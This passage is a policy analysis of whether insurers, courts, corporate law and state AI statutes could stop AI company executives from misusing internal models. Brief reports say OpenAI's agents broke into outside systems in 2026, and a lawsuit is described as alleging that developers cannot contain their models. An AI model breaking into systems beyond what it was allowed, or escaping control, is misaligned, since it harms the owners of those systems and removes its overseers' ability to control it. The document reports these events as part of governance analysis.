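Only the smaller coverage limits are realistic. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per client, according to CSIS. OpenAI has reportedly secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though Semafor notes that the figure is disputed. No AI company is known to have bought cover for its models approaching the billions of dollars that a large company can buy for its buildings.

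A founder would barely notice the discount anyway. It would save $1.5 million a year, which is one millionth of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Krudy reported for Anthropic's November 2026 listing. Ten years of savings would total a hundred-thousandth of the company's value, so a founder who thinks the lock would slow research even slightly will decide the discount isn't worth it.

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, has the same problem. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore found that most security controls cost far more than they save in premiums. They compare the discounts to cheap cinema tickets for students, which please people who are already studying but don't lead anyone to enroll at university. They also argue that a sensible company will already have any control worth its cost, because the company itself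 bears much of the loss from a breach. That argument fails for limits on leaders, because the person deciding whether to adopt a control is the one it would restrain, and outsiders may bear most of the harm.

Refusing cover is a stronger threat than withholding a discount, because many businesses will not deal with an uninsured supplier. CSIS gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, which could not unload at most major ports once sanctions cut off their insurance.

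Frontier AI companies are less exposed to this threat. Their customers have only a few suppliers to choose from and accept contracts that favour the seller. OpenAI's standard terms generally limit its liability to a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Customers who accept those terms are unlikely to insist that OpenAI carry insurance that places conditions on its chief executive.

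The company can also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that covers its parent's risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea. A captive has little independence from the executives whose conduct it would have to question.

### What cyber insurers came to require

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, because cyber insurers also had to judge a fast-changing technology inside their clients' computer systems, and for a long time they judged it badly. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and reviewed other research, with evidence running to 2019. One study of American regulatory filings found that 45% of the formulas for setting premiums did not include security. Another study found that 44 application forms collected only very basic information about clients' technology. Underwriters often skipped the form with larger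 clients and asked questions at a meeting or by telephone, and some of the questions went unanswered.

Insurers rarely wrote security duties into their contracts. One insurer refused under such a clause to pay a health-care company that had kept factory-default settings and used software too old to patch. Woods and Moore report that many people in the market said the client should have negotiated the clause away.

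They put much of the blame on competition. Brokers steered clients to whichever insurer asked the fewest questions. Brokers also earned a percentage of the premium, so they had no reason to seek a cheaper policy with stricter duties. The payment card companies avoided this problem by writing one security standard together and threatening to cut off merchants who ignored it. Insurers that tried the same would probably break competition law.

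Insurers have since become stricter. Trout reports that they now broadly agree on requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and software that monitors each device for signs of attack. Many also scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also links the spread of multi-factor authentication to insurers' nervousness in the 2010s.

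It is harder to tell whether clients suffered fewer losses as a result. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but insurers can profit by charging enough, even if their clients are no safer. All of Woods and Moore's interviewees thought that the experts insurers send in after a breach reduce its cost. The evidence for prevention was much thinner, and sellers of security products had not shown that their products reduce losses, whereas makers of fire doors have.

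Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that liability insurers will price cover in ways that make AI companies safer. According to CSIS's summary of their study of the cyber record, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their requirements unevenly, and arguably helped to finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. Trout, who is more hopeful, reports that some insurers also supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written finding could become evidence of negligence. This lowers the insurer's bill but leaves the client ignorant of what went wrong.

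CSIS attributes the failure to weak verification. Insurers could not see inside their clients' systems, did not pool their data on incidents and never settled on a standard that an auditor could check. Trout's account of continuous scanning suggests that insurers can now see more of their clients' systems. But scanning for problems such as unpatched servers will not reveal a chief executive's unlogged session with an internal model. To detect that, an insurer would need intrusive access to internal systems, which EconoFact notes even ordinary cyber risks can require.

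The controls that cyber insurers did manage to spread are also designed to keep intruders out, not to restrain executives. Multi-factor authentication, for example, confirms the chief executive's identity at login without limiting what they can do afterwards.

### When insurance makes clients safer

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the sceptics have shown only that insurance can fail, and tries to identify when it works. For Trout, this depends on how careful a company would be without insurance. If the company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only make it less careful, but if something is making it too careless, an insurer may push it back toward the right level.

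For example, in a row of wooden houses, an owner who fireproofs one house also protects the neighbours but gets no payment from them, so owners spend too little on fireproofing. An insurer that covers the whole street would save money on every house the fireproofing protects, so it has good reason to pay for some of the work.

Trout finds several such distortions in frontier AI. Companies are racing for market share. Rivals can copy safety research that one company paid for, and an accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and the company that races hardest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A large enough disaster would leave a company judgment-proof, unable to pay for all the damage.

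Trout argues that insurers are most likely to correct these distortions when they cover rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for everyday product faults. The law should make clear who is liable, so that insurers spend their money on preventing harm instead of shifting blame. One insurer should cover most of the industry, so that it benefits from research that makes every client safer. Trout would prefer a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. A mutual would be more independent than a captive, which is owned by the company it insures, because no single company would control the mutual's board.

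Such an insurer can do some good without pricing each client precisely. If premiums rise with the scale of a company's activity, the company pays some of the cost of a future disaster now, while its executives are deciding how fast to go. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but completed this research before joining and without its funding.

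This is a good answer to the claim that insurance can only encourage carelessness, but it applies mostly to accidents. A careless chief executive and an insurer both want to avoid an accident, so the insurer can offer advice and expect some cooperation. A chief executive who is planning to misuse a model wants what the insurer is trying to prevent, and will hide the plan from both the insurer and the board. The insurer's most likely allies are then the other directors, who have their own money to protect.

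### Insurance for directors and officers

Directors' and officers' insurance covers legal claims against a company's directors and executives personally. A $300 million policy limit is tiny compared with the value of a frontier AI company, but it far exceeds most directors' savings, and many people would refuse a board seat without this cover. An insurer that threatened to withdraw it could therefore put pressure on a board in a way that the company's other insurers could not.

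The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who work in this market. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), they found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the public companies whose leaders they covered, and seldom asked them to improve their governance. In related work, they found that underwriters do try to judge managers' character and a company's culture when setting the price. So an insurer may form a view of a chief executive before selling the policy, but do little with it until someone sues.

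One reason is that managers choose the policy but shareholders pay for it. An insurer that offered a lower premium in return for inspecting the chief executive's conduct would be asking the chief executive to give up freedom to save shareholders' money. A competitor that asked for no inspection would probably win the business. Baker and Griffith's evidence is about twenty years old and mostly concerns lawsuits by shareholders, but these incentives have not changed much.

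The usual terms further weaken the insurer's interest in restraining executives. These policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, crime and illegal personal profit, so the insurer may owe less when a leader's misconduct is more serious. Insurers have a good reason for these exclusions, since people insured against the consequences of their own crimes might commit more of them.

The exclusion typically applies only after a court's final judgment, so until then the insurer pays the accused executive's lawyers. Most cases settle before judgment, and the insurer often contributes to the settlement. One executive's guilt also usually does not cancel cover for directors who took no part.

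In the first section's example, suppose a court rules in a final judgment that the chief executive used a model to break into a regulator's computers. The insurer can refuse to pay the damages the chief executive owes and may try to recover the legal fees. It may still have to pay for the other directors if someone sues them for ignoring the missing logs, so it has some reason to care whether the board supervises the chief executive. But if nobody discovers the misuse, the insurer loses nothing because there is no claim.

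A wealthy founder can take the insurer's place. Tesla disclosed in 2020 that it had not renewed its directors' and officers' policy because insurers wanted disproportionately high premiums. Elon Musk agreed to provide equivalent cover personally for a year. High premiums are supposed to push a company to fix whatever worries its insurers, but Tesla's directors ended up relying for their own financial protection on the executive they were meant to supervise.

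### The market in 2026

Most insurers are trying to avoid AI risks rather than manage them. According to CSIS, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers have filed to exclude AI from future policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests. The broadest wording, from W. R. Berkley, excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could void a client's cover just by alleging that AI played a part. Some insurers, including AIG, have secured the right to exclude AI but have not yet done so.

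The industry's own test of what it can insure explains the retreat. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, judged generative AI against nine long-standing criteria and found that it clearly failed three and strained five. One failure was the lack of a typical loss on which to base a premium. A false promise by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Another was the size of the worst case, because a single flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also knew far less than their clients about how those clients used AI.

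That last failure would be especially severe for misuse by leaders, because the insurer would know less than the company, and most people at the company would know less than the chief executive.

Specialist insurers are doing better at verification. AIUC covers a client only if its AI agents pass an auditable safety standard, and outside evaluators repeat the tests every quarter. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool itself and insures the tool's performance. Insurers can therefore demand real evidence about an AI system, but these policies cover products that a client sells or uses openly. No specialist policy is known to require logs of executives' own AI sessions.

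In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors about the gap. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover the harm. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement and that the company disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' cover. Those costs could reflect worries about AI or just the greater risk of lawsuits that comes with listing shares.

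CSIS reports that the new exclusions also apply to directors' and officers' policies. They might help, because a director who would have to pay personally for overlooking a chief executive's misuse has more reason to ask who reads the logs. But they could also discourage careful people from serving on the board and leave those seats to the founder's friends.

### Nuclear power and the executives of Peach Bottom

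American nuclear power is the best evidence that an industry's insurance arrangements can influence top executives. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the utilities that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, to every plant and grades what they find. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual that insures the plants themselves, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums. Chief executives also learn one another's grades, so a poor result embarrasses them in front of their peers.

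Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the hardest case. INPO had criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO bypassed the executives and told the company's board that corporate management was at fault. The chairman and the president both left soon afterwards.

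INPO gave the directors a judgment they could not easily ignore, though it had no power to dismiss anyone. The judgment came from experts with no interest in a rival's success, while the closed plant was costing the company money every day. Trout reports that serious safety incidents across the American nuclear fleet have fallen more than tenfold, and credits the insurers with a good part of the decline. At Peach Bottom, the regulator's shutdown probably mattered more than the insurance premium, since years of criticism from INPO alone had not persuaded the company's leaders to act.

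The AI industry lacks several conditions that made this work. Philadelphia Electric's board could remove its executives because they did not hold a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg does hold a majority at Meta, so its board could not remove him. Most utilities then had regional monopolies and lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect them. An AI company would fear that a rival's inspectors would learn its research secrets.

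Utilities also had a direct financial reason to want badly managed utilities to improve. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every operator must contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance can cover. No such rule requires Anthropic to help pay for a disaster at OpenAI.

Inspectors would also have more trouble detecting an executive's misuse of AI than lapses at a nuclear plant. The United States has around a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, and colleagues can see an operator who falls asleep in the control room, whereas a chief executive can misuse a model alone at a laptop. INPO's inspectors were looking for negligence, which people tend to hide less carefully than a deliberate plan.

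One advantage in AI is that there are only a few leading developers. Researchers from two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already worked with AIUC and large insurers on a July 2026 report about insuring AI. If the leading developers formed a mutual, its inspectors could start with checks that reveal few secrets, such as whether any executive can switch off a log.

### Compulsory cover and catastrophe bonds

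Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed that governments require frontier AI companies to carry insurance, on the model of nuclear power. A company could then not escape an insurer's conditions by going without cover. But, as Weil and Arnold (2025) argue, insurance probably will not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law also makes them liable for it.

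The design of the requirement matters a great deal. Trout warns against a broad but shallow one, under which companies would buy modest cover for everyday losses from whichever insurer asked the fewest questions. Trout instead proposes a requirement that covers only catastrophes, demands high limits and forbids pure captives, to push developers into a mutual. CSIS proposes that the government prepare a public backstop behind private cover, and cites one sketch in which each developer would insure roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions would cover losses above that. With limits that high, the lock in the earlier example would easily pay for itself, although the saving would still be small compared with the value of the company.

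None of these plans would do much to restrain leaders if the policies kept the usual exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing. A legislature could require insurers to pay victims even when an executive acted on purpose, and let the insurers recover the money from the executive. British motor insurance works roughly this way when a driver deliberately runs someone down. An insurer with that obligation would have a strong reason to ask who can use an AI company's unreleased models unsupervised. But it might refuse to sell the policy, and the government would then have to provide the cover itself or stop the company from operating.

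Catastrophe bonds could supply some of the money that insurers lack. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains how one would work. Investors pay into a separate legal entity, which holds their money in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them regular interest for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the investors' money goes toward the losses. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a developer's licence.

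A bond for $2 billion would have the same effect as the largest policy in the table. If investors believed the lock on executives' access cut the yearly chance of a payout by half a percentage point, they should accept about $10 million less in interest each year. The disaster would be difficult to define, because investors will want a trigger everyone can observe, such as a certain amount of damage, and a leader's secret misuse might never set it off. They will also want to exclude disasters the developer causes on purpose, for the same reason insurers do.

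A simpler clause might avoid both problems by raising the bond's interest rate one percentage point whenever an independent reader could not confirm that the company had logged every executive's use of its internal models. On a $2 billion bond, that would cost $20 million a year, which a founder could easily afford. But the increase would be public, so the directors and everyone who trades the bond would know at once that the logs had stopped.

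## Could courts make a company or its directors pay for a leader's misuse?

Liability insurers need to worry only about claims that someone might win in court. If a leader misuses an AI model, the victims can sue the company for their losses, and shareholders can sue the directors for failing to supervise the leader. Any money the shareholders win normally goes to the company.

### When victims sue the company

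In the United States, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee causes while doing the job, even if it had forbidden the conduct. Courts often ask whether the employee acted at least partly to serve the employer. The chief executive in the first section's example uses a model against a regulator that is investigating the company, so the company would probably be liable. If the chief executive used the model to spy on a former spouse, the company could argue that this was a private matter. The spouse would then have to show that the company itself was careless, perhaps because it let one person run a model without safeguards or logs.

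A company is most likely to have to pay for a leader's misuse when the leader was trying to help the company. That is useful because shareholders would otherwise have the least reason to object in those cases.

Victims can also sue the leader. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names both OpenAI and Sam Altman as defendants. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* (2026), Florida alleges that ChatGPT's launch was deceptive and that safety warnings went unheeded. That case concerns a public product, not an executive's private use of a model.

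Private use would be much harder to prove, because the regulator would have to trace the break-in to the company and then show who ordered it. A court can make the company hand over its records and can penalise it for destroying evidence once it expected a lawsuit, but it can't obtain logs that the company never kept. A company that doesn't log its chief executive's sessions is therefore harder to sue, and its lawyers may well realise this.

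Some victims will never sue. An official who drops an investigation after seeing the embarrassing material has good reason to keep quiet, and the public usually has no legal claim over the dropped investigation.

### A harm larger than the company

In 2025 Trout asked which AI developers would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full, if they faced an unexpected $20 billion bill, roughly the most that insurers might cover. The technology giants could pay, but many startups probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might have paid by raising more money.

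The leading startups have since outgrown that test. Anthropic raised about four times as much in its listing, and SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). For companies of this size, the problem arises only with harms in the trillions.

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its leader's misuse of a model does $6 trillion of damage. Suppose also that a control would halve that chance.

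| Whose losses count | Loss if the misuse happens | Yearly value of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $6 trillion | $3 billion |
| The company's, if victims always win | $1.5 trillion | $750 million |
| The company's, if victims can prove one case in four | $1.5 trillion, a quarter of the time | $188 million |

If the control costs $1 billion a year because it slows research, the public would want the company to adopt it, but the company would refuse. Victims might not even get the $1.5 trillion. Trout points out that much of a startup's value lies in its research and staff. Research is hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and California does not enforce contracts that would stop staff from joining a competitor.

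But a $2 million lock on executives' access, like the one in the insurance example, is well worth its cost in every row of the table. A company's limited ability to pay can explain why it would refuse expensive controls, but not why it would refuse a log and a second approver.

The better explanation is that the person deciding gets little of the benefit. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 1.4% of the company. In the last row's case, an owner with that stake would save about $2.6 million a year, and might gladly give that up to keep unsupervised access.

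### Court orders instead of damages

A court can also order a company to do something or to stop, and such an order works even if the company could never pay for the harm. If a judge required an outside monitor to read the logs of executives' sessions, that requirement would be a binding control on the chief executive.

In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after the filing and would resume once it had more safeguards. It may have had other reasons to pause, since its agents had broken into outside systems that summer.

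Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined on 12 November, goes further. The plaintiffs want a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
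- building artificial general intelligence or anything more capable
- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs allege that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems, and quote the leaders' warnings as evidence, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the business it oversees, but none of the leaders personally. None of the five practices is misuse by an executive. No court has ruled on the claims.

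The method could apply to a case about a leader, though. Amodei has written that AI companies are a risk, so Anthropic's directors would struggle to claim that no one had foreseen the danger. Unfortunately, if such statements can be used against directors, executives have a reason to stop making them.

### What directors owe their shareholders

Anthropic, like many large American companies, is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs what its directors owe shareholders. In *Caremark* (1996), the state's Court of Chancery said directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about lawbreaking reaches them. It also called a claim for failing to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable on such a claim only if they set up no reporting system or consciously failed to monitor the one they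 had, so carelessness isn't enough.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a company that made ice cream and little else. According to the shareholder who sued, managers received ten positive tests for the bacterium listeria during 2014. The board did not discuss the problem until February 2015, after a recall had begun. Three people died in the outbreak.

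A lower court had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections. The Supreme Court reversed because those measures operated below the board, which had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report to it on the subject. The court also doubted that one director could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, because the director owed his career to the chief executive's family. Many directors at founder-led companies might have a similar conflict.

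The Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Shareholders had sued the head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring complaints of sexual harassment and committing harassment himself. The court held that officers must watch for trouble in their own areas and report it upwards, though they too are liable only for bad faith. An officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because it concerns another department.

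If the head of infrastructure in the running example is senior enough to count as an officer, this gives them a legal reason to tell the board about a request for an unlogged model. It is also easier to tell a chief executive that you could be personally liable than that you don't trust them.

The case ended five weeks later, when the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against the officer in its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023). The shareholders had neither asked the board to sue him nor shown that asking would be futile. The claim belonged to the company, so it was up to the board to decide whether to sue.

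That rule matters greatly where a founder influences the directors. Anthropic's shareholders would have to ask its board to sue the chief executive, or show that at least half of the directors could not judge the request fairly. According to the Associated Press, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the seven directors directly. The trust also nominates the seventh, who may break ties, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. By that account, the trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it appears.

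### How often these claims survive

Skadden's *Delaware Courts Examine Caremark After Marchand and Clovis* (2020) describes the oversight claims in *Marchand* and a case soon after it as the first in more than two decades to survive a motion to dismiss. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counts 21 later rulings on such motions. About 44% of the claims survived in the first 14 months after *Marchand*, but only one in 12 over the next two years. *2024 Caremark Developments* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2024) still found the courts more receptive than they used to be.

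Survival only means that the case can continue. It often leads to a settlement, which insurers may pay, so few directors lose their own money. But directors still face years of questions under oath, which most would go to some trouble to avoid.

In the nearest precedent for controls on access to technology, the shareholders lost. They had sued over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, in the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Arne M. Sorenson*. The court agreed that boards should monitor cybersecurity, but dismissed the case because Marriott's directors had neither completely failed to do so nor ignored known violations.

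### The 2025 changes to Delaware law

In 2025 Delaware made it easier for controlling shareholders to do business with their own companies. Previously, courts deferred to such a deal only if both an independent committee and the other shareholders had approved it. Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that either approval is now enough, except when the controller is taking the company private. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) adds that this approval protects the controller, directors and officers from both damages and court orders. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026.

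Suppose a founder with most of the votes wants to give a private venture early access to an unreleased model. If a committee of independent directors knows the facts and approves in good faith, shareholders will have little chance of overturning the deal. The founder therefore has some reason to disclose it, but the committee may be a weak check because the founder's votes may have put its members on the board.

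The protection covers approved transactions, so it should not help a leader who uses a model secretly. But the 2025 law makes secret misuse harder to expose, because it narrowed the records that shareholders can demand before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Ryan Philp, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, had told Legal Dive that access to records was helping more oversight claims survive. Minutes were enough in *Marchand* because of what they left out, but they would reveal much less about a chief executive's sessions with a model.

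### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose?

If Anthropic's directors neglect the company's public benefit purpose, only shareholders can sue, not the people affected by the company's conduct. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed, they can instead own shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less.

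Anthropic's listing made this threshold far easier to meet. At the offering's valuation, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares at the offer price. A small group of worried investors could now bring a case. The Long-Term Benefit Trust apparently could not bring one alone, because it holds a single share with no financial rights.

Such a suit would be hard to win, because the law protects any balancing decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Directors who fail this test are still unlikely to owe damages unless they had a conflict of interest or the company's charter is stricter than the default.

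The reporting duty may be more useful. A public benefit corporation must give shareholders a statement at least every two years that sets out its objectives, how it measures progress toward them and the facts about that progress. Directors choose the measures, which could include the share of executives' model sessions that an independent reviewer has checked.

### The records a careful board would keep

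Suppose the chief executive's attack on the regulator comes to light and shareholders sue. The case against the chief executive is straightforward, because they knowingly broke the law. The case against the other directors depends on what they did beforehand. If they never asked who could use the company's internal models, their position is like that of Blue Bell's board, provided a court agrees that preventing misuse of its models is as central to an AI company as food safety is to an ice cream maker. If they received regular reports but missed the one unlogged session, their position is closer to that of Marriott's board.

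A board that wanted to be safe from such a claim would keep:

- the written mandate of a committee responsible for internal model use, including by executives, and a schedule of its meetings
- a rule that managers must report every exception to logging or two-person authorisation, with a signed reason for each
- reports from someone outside the chief executive's control who has read a sample of the logs
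- minutes showing what the directors asked and what they did about bad news

Directors can meet this duty even if the company's controls don't work. The *Marchand* court said it was examining whether the board had tried, not how effective its system was. This test rewards documentation more than results, so a board with good paperwork and weak controls is safer in court than one with strong controls and no minutes. Courts have a sensible reason for this approach, since judges would do a poor job of second-guessing every company's security.

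Documentation also puts some pressure on directors to act. Once board minutes record that the chief executive has twice switched off the logs, they become evidence against directors who do nothing. Some directors will respond by fixing the problem, and others will ask for vaguer reports.

Logs create a similar conflict. They protect directors by showing that someone was watching, but they also help victims prove their case against the company. A chief executive who dislikes logs can raise that risk with the board, but directors who want to avoid personal liability should give more weight to the protection logs offer them.

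### Leaders beyond the reach of courts

Liability does not deter a leader who expects to succeed in using AI to seize control of a state, because a leader who succeeded would not pay damages, and a fine would come too late to matter.

But such a leader would probably need help at the start, and the helpers can't be sure the leader will succeed. Suppose a general counsel thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the leader will end up above the law. If that doesn't happen, the courts will still work, and the general counsel will have to explain why nobody told the board about the unlogged copy. Most misuse would also be far less ambitious than a coup and would leave the courts as strong as before.

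The threat of liability could make things worse once a leader has committed a serious crime with a model, because the leader may see more power as the only way to escape punishment. Courts do the most good if directors and officers are worried enough about liability to stop the first unlogged session, when the leader can still back down without losing much.

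## Do AI laws, or the expectation of them, lead companies to check their leaders?

Legislatures can require controls before a leader does harm, whereas courts usually act afterward. The main AI rules in California, New York and the European Union require companies to explain how they manage dangerous models, including those that only their own staff use, but none requires a control that the chief executive cannot lift. Public officials won their strongest limit so far on an AI company's leaders by bargaining with OpenAI in 2025, under much older laws on charities.

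### Why a company might act before a law does

A company may restrain itself in the hope of avoiding regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how this could work. People who want a strict law have to put money and effort into organising and lobbying for it, and if companies voluntarily fix enough of the problem, the remaining gain may not be worth it. The paper tested this idea on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a sign of how likely regulation was. Companies cut their releases more where regulation was more likely.

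Even modest voluntary restraint can reduce support for regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) found in experiments that fairly weak voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less keen on strict environmental rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. Joining a programme doesn't guarantee better conduct, either. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved more slowly than companies outside it.

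Suppose a strict law on AI executives would cost a company $300 million and has a 20% chance of passing. Two-person authorisation that binds the chief executive would cost $10 million and cut that chance to 10%, for an expected saving of $30 million. An ethics adviser who can only warn the chief executive might cost $1 million and cut the chance to 12%, for an expected saving of $24 million. After costs, the company would expect to save $23 million with the adviser and $20 million with the binding control. If the chance of a law were only 2%, and each option cut it in the same proportion, the binding control would lose money and the adviser would still pay for itself.

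So the threat of a law encourages companies to adopt the least burdensome measures that will reassure legislators, who may struggle to tell a binding control from an advisory one.

AI companies' early choices have influenced the law. California's legislature noted in SB 53, its 2025 act on frontier AI, that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published safety frameworks, and it made them compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Both the companies' frameworks and the law mostly concern what models can do, rather than what executives do with them. If a leading company had published a rule binding its own chief executive, legislators could have copied it.

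### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework has to describe how the company:

- reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company
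- manages catastrophic risk from that internal use
- protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties"

The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

A chief executive is an internal party, so the rule on weights could in principle cover one who plants a secret loyalty in a model. But the rule covers only unauthorised changes, and the company decides who can authorise them, so it doesn't restrict a chief executive who has that authority.

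The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most other misuse by leaders. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model's cyberattack counts only if it happens with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the first section's example, the chief executive personally directs the attack on the regulator, so it probably would not count, however much damage it did. The legislature had reason to worry about models acting on their own, but this requirement makes the law less likely to cover a leader who closely supervises the misuse than one who leaves the model unsupervised.

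The definitions were too narrow to cover even some models that acted outside human control. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

The most useful part of SB 53 for binding a leader is the requirement that a company follow its published framework. If the framework required executives to get a second person's approval before using an unlogged model, breaking that rule would also break the law. A chief executive could still get the rule changed, but the company would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which would alert directors, staff and reporters.

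The same duty also encourages companies to write vague plans, because a company is less likely to violate a plan that commits it to little. Delaney and colleagues note that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for these plans. A violation costs the company at most $1 million, less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its listing, and the Act sets no separate penalty for the chief executive.

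California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more willing to bring broader claims. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he sued OpenAI on 15 November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He also alleges in the suit that the company is a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). These accusations concern the company's safeguards and safety claims, not an executive's private use of a model. But a company that advertised controls on its leaders but lacked them could face a similar accusation of deception.

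### New York's power to write rules

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced the Act's original text with one close to California's. The new text defines catastrophic risk the same way, so it has the same gap for leaders who direct a model themselves. New York is stricter about timing. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must report on internal use at least every three months unless the state agrees to a longer interval. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

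Large developers must also give the state three contacts for official inquiries, but the Act does not make any of them answerable for the company's conduct. A listed company must name anyone who owns an interest of 50% or more. This rule could miss a founder who controls most of the votes with a much smaller financial stake.

The Act's biggest advantage is that officials can add to it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services can write whatever rules it needs to carry out the Act, a broad power that California's agency lacks. The department already requires the highest-ranking executive of a bank or insurer to sign a yearly statement on whether the company complied with its cybersecurity regulation. A similar rule could make an AI company's chief executive certify that the logs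 cover every executive. The certification would not stop anyone from misusing the company's AI, but a false one would be good evidence in a later investigation.

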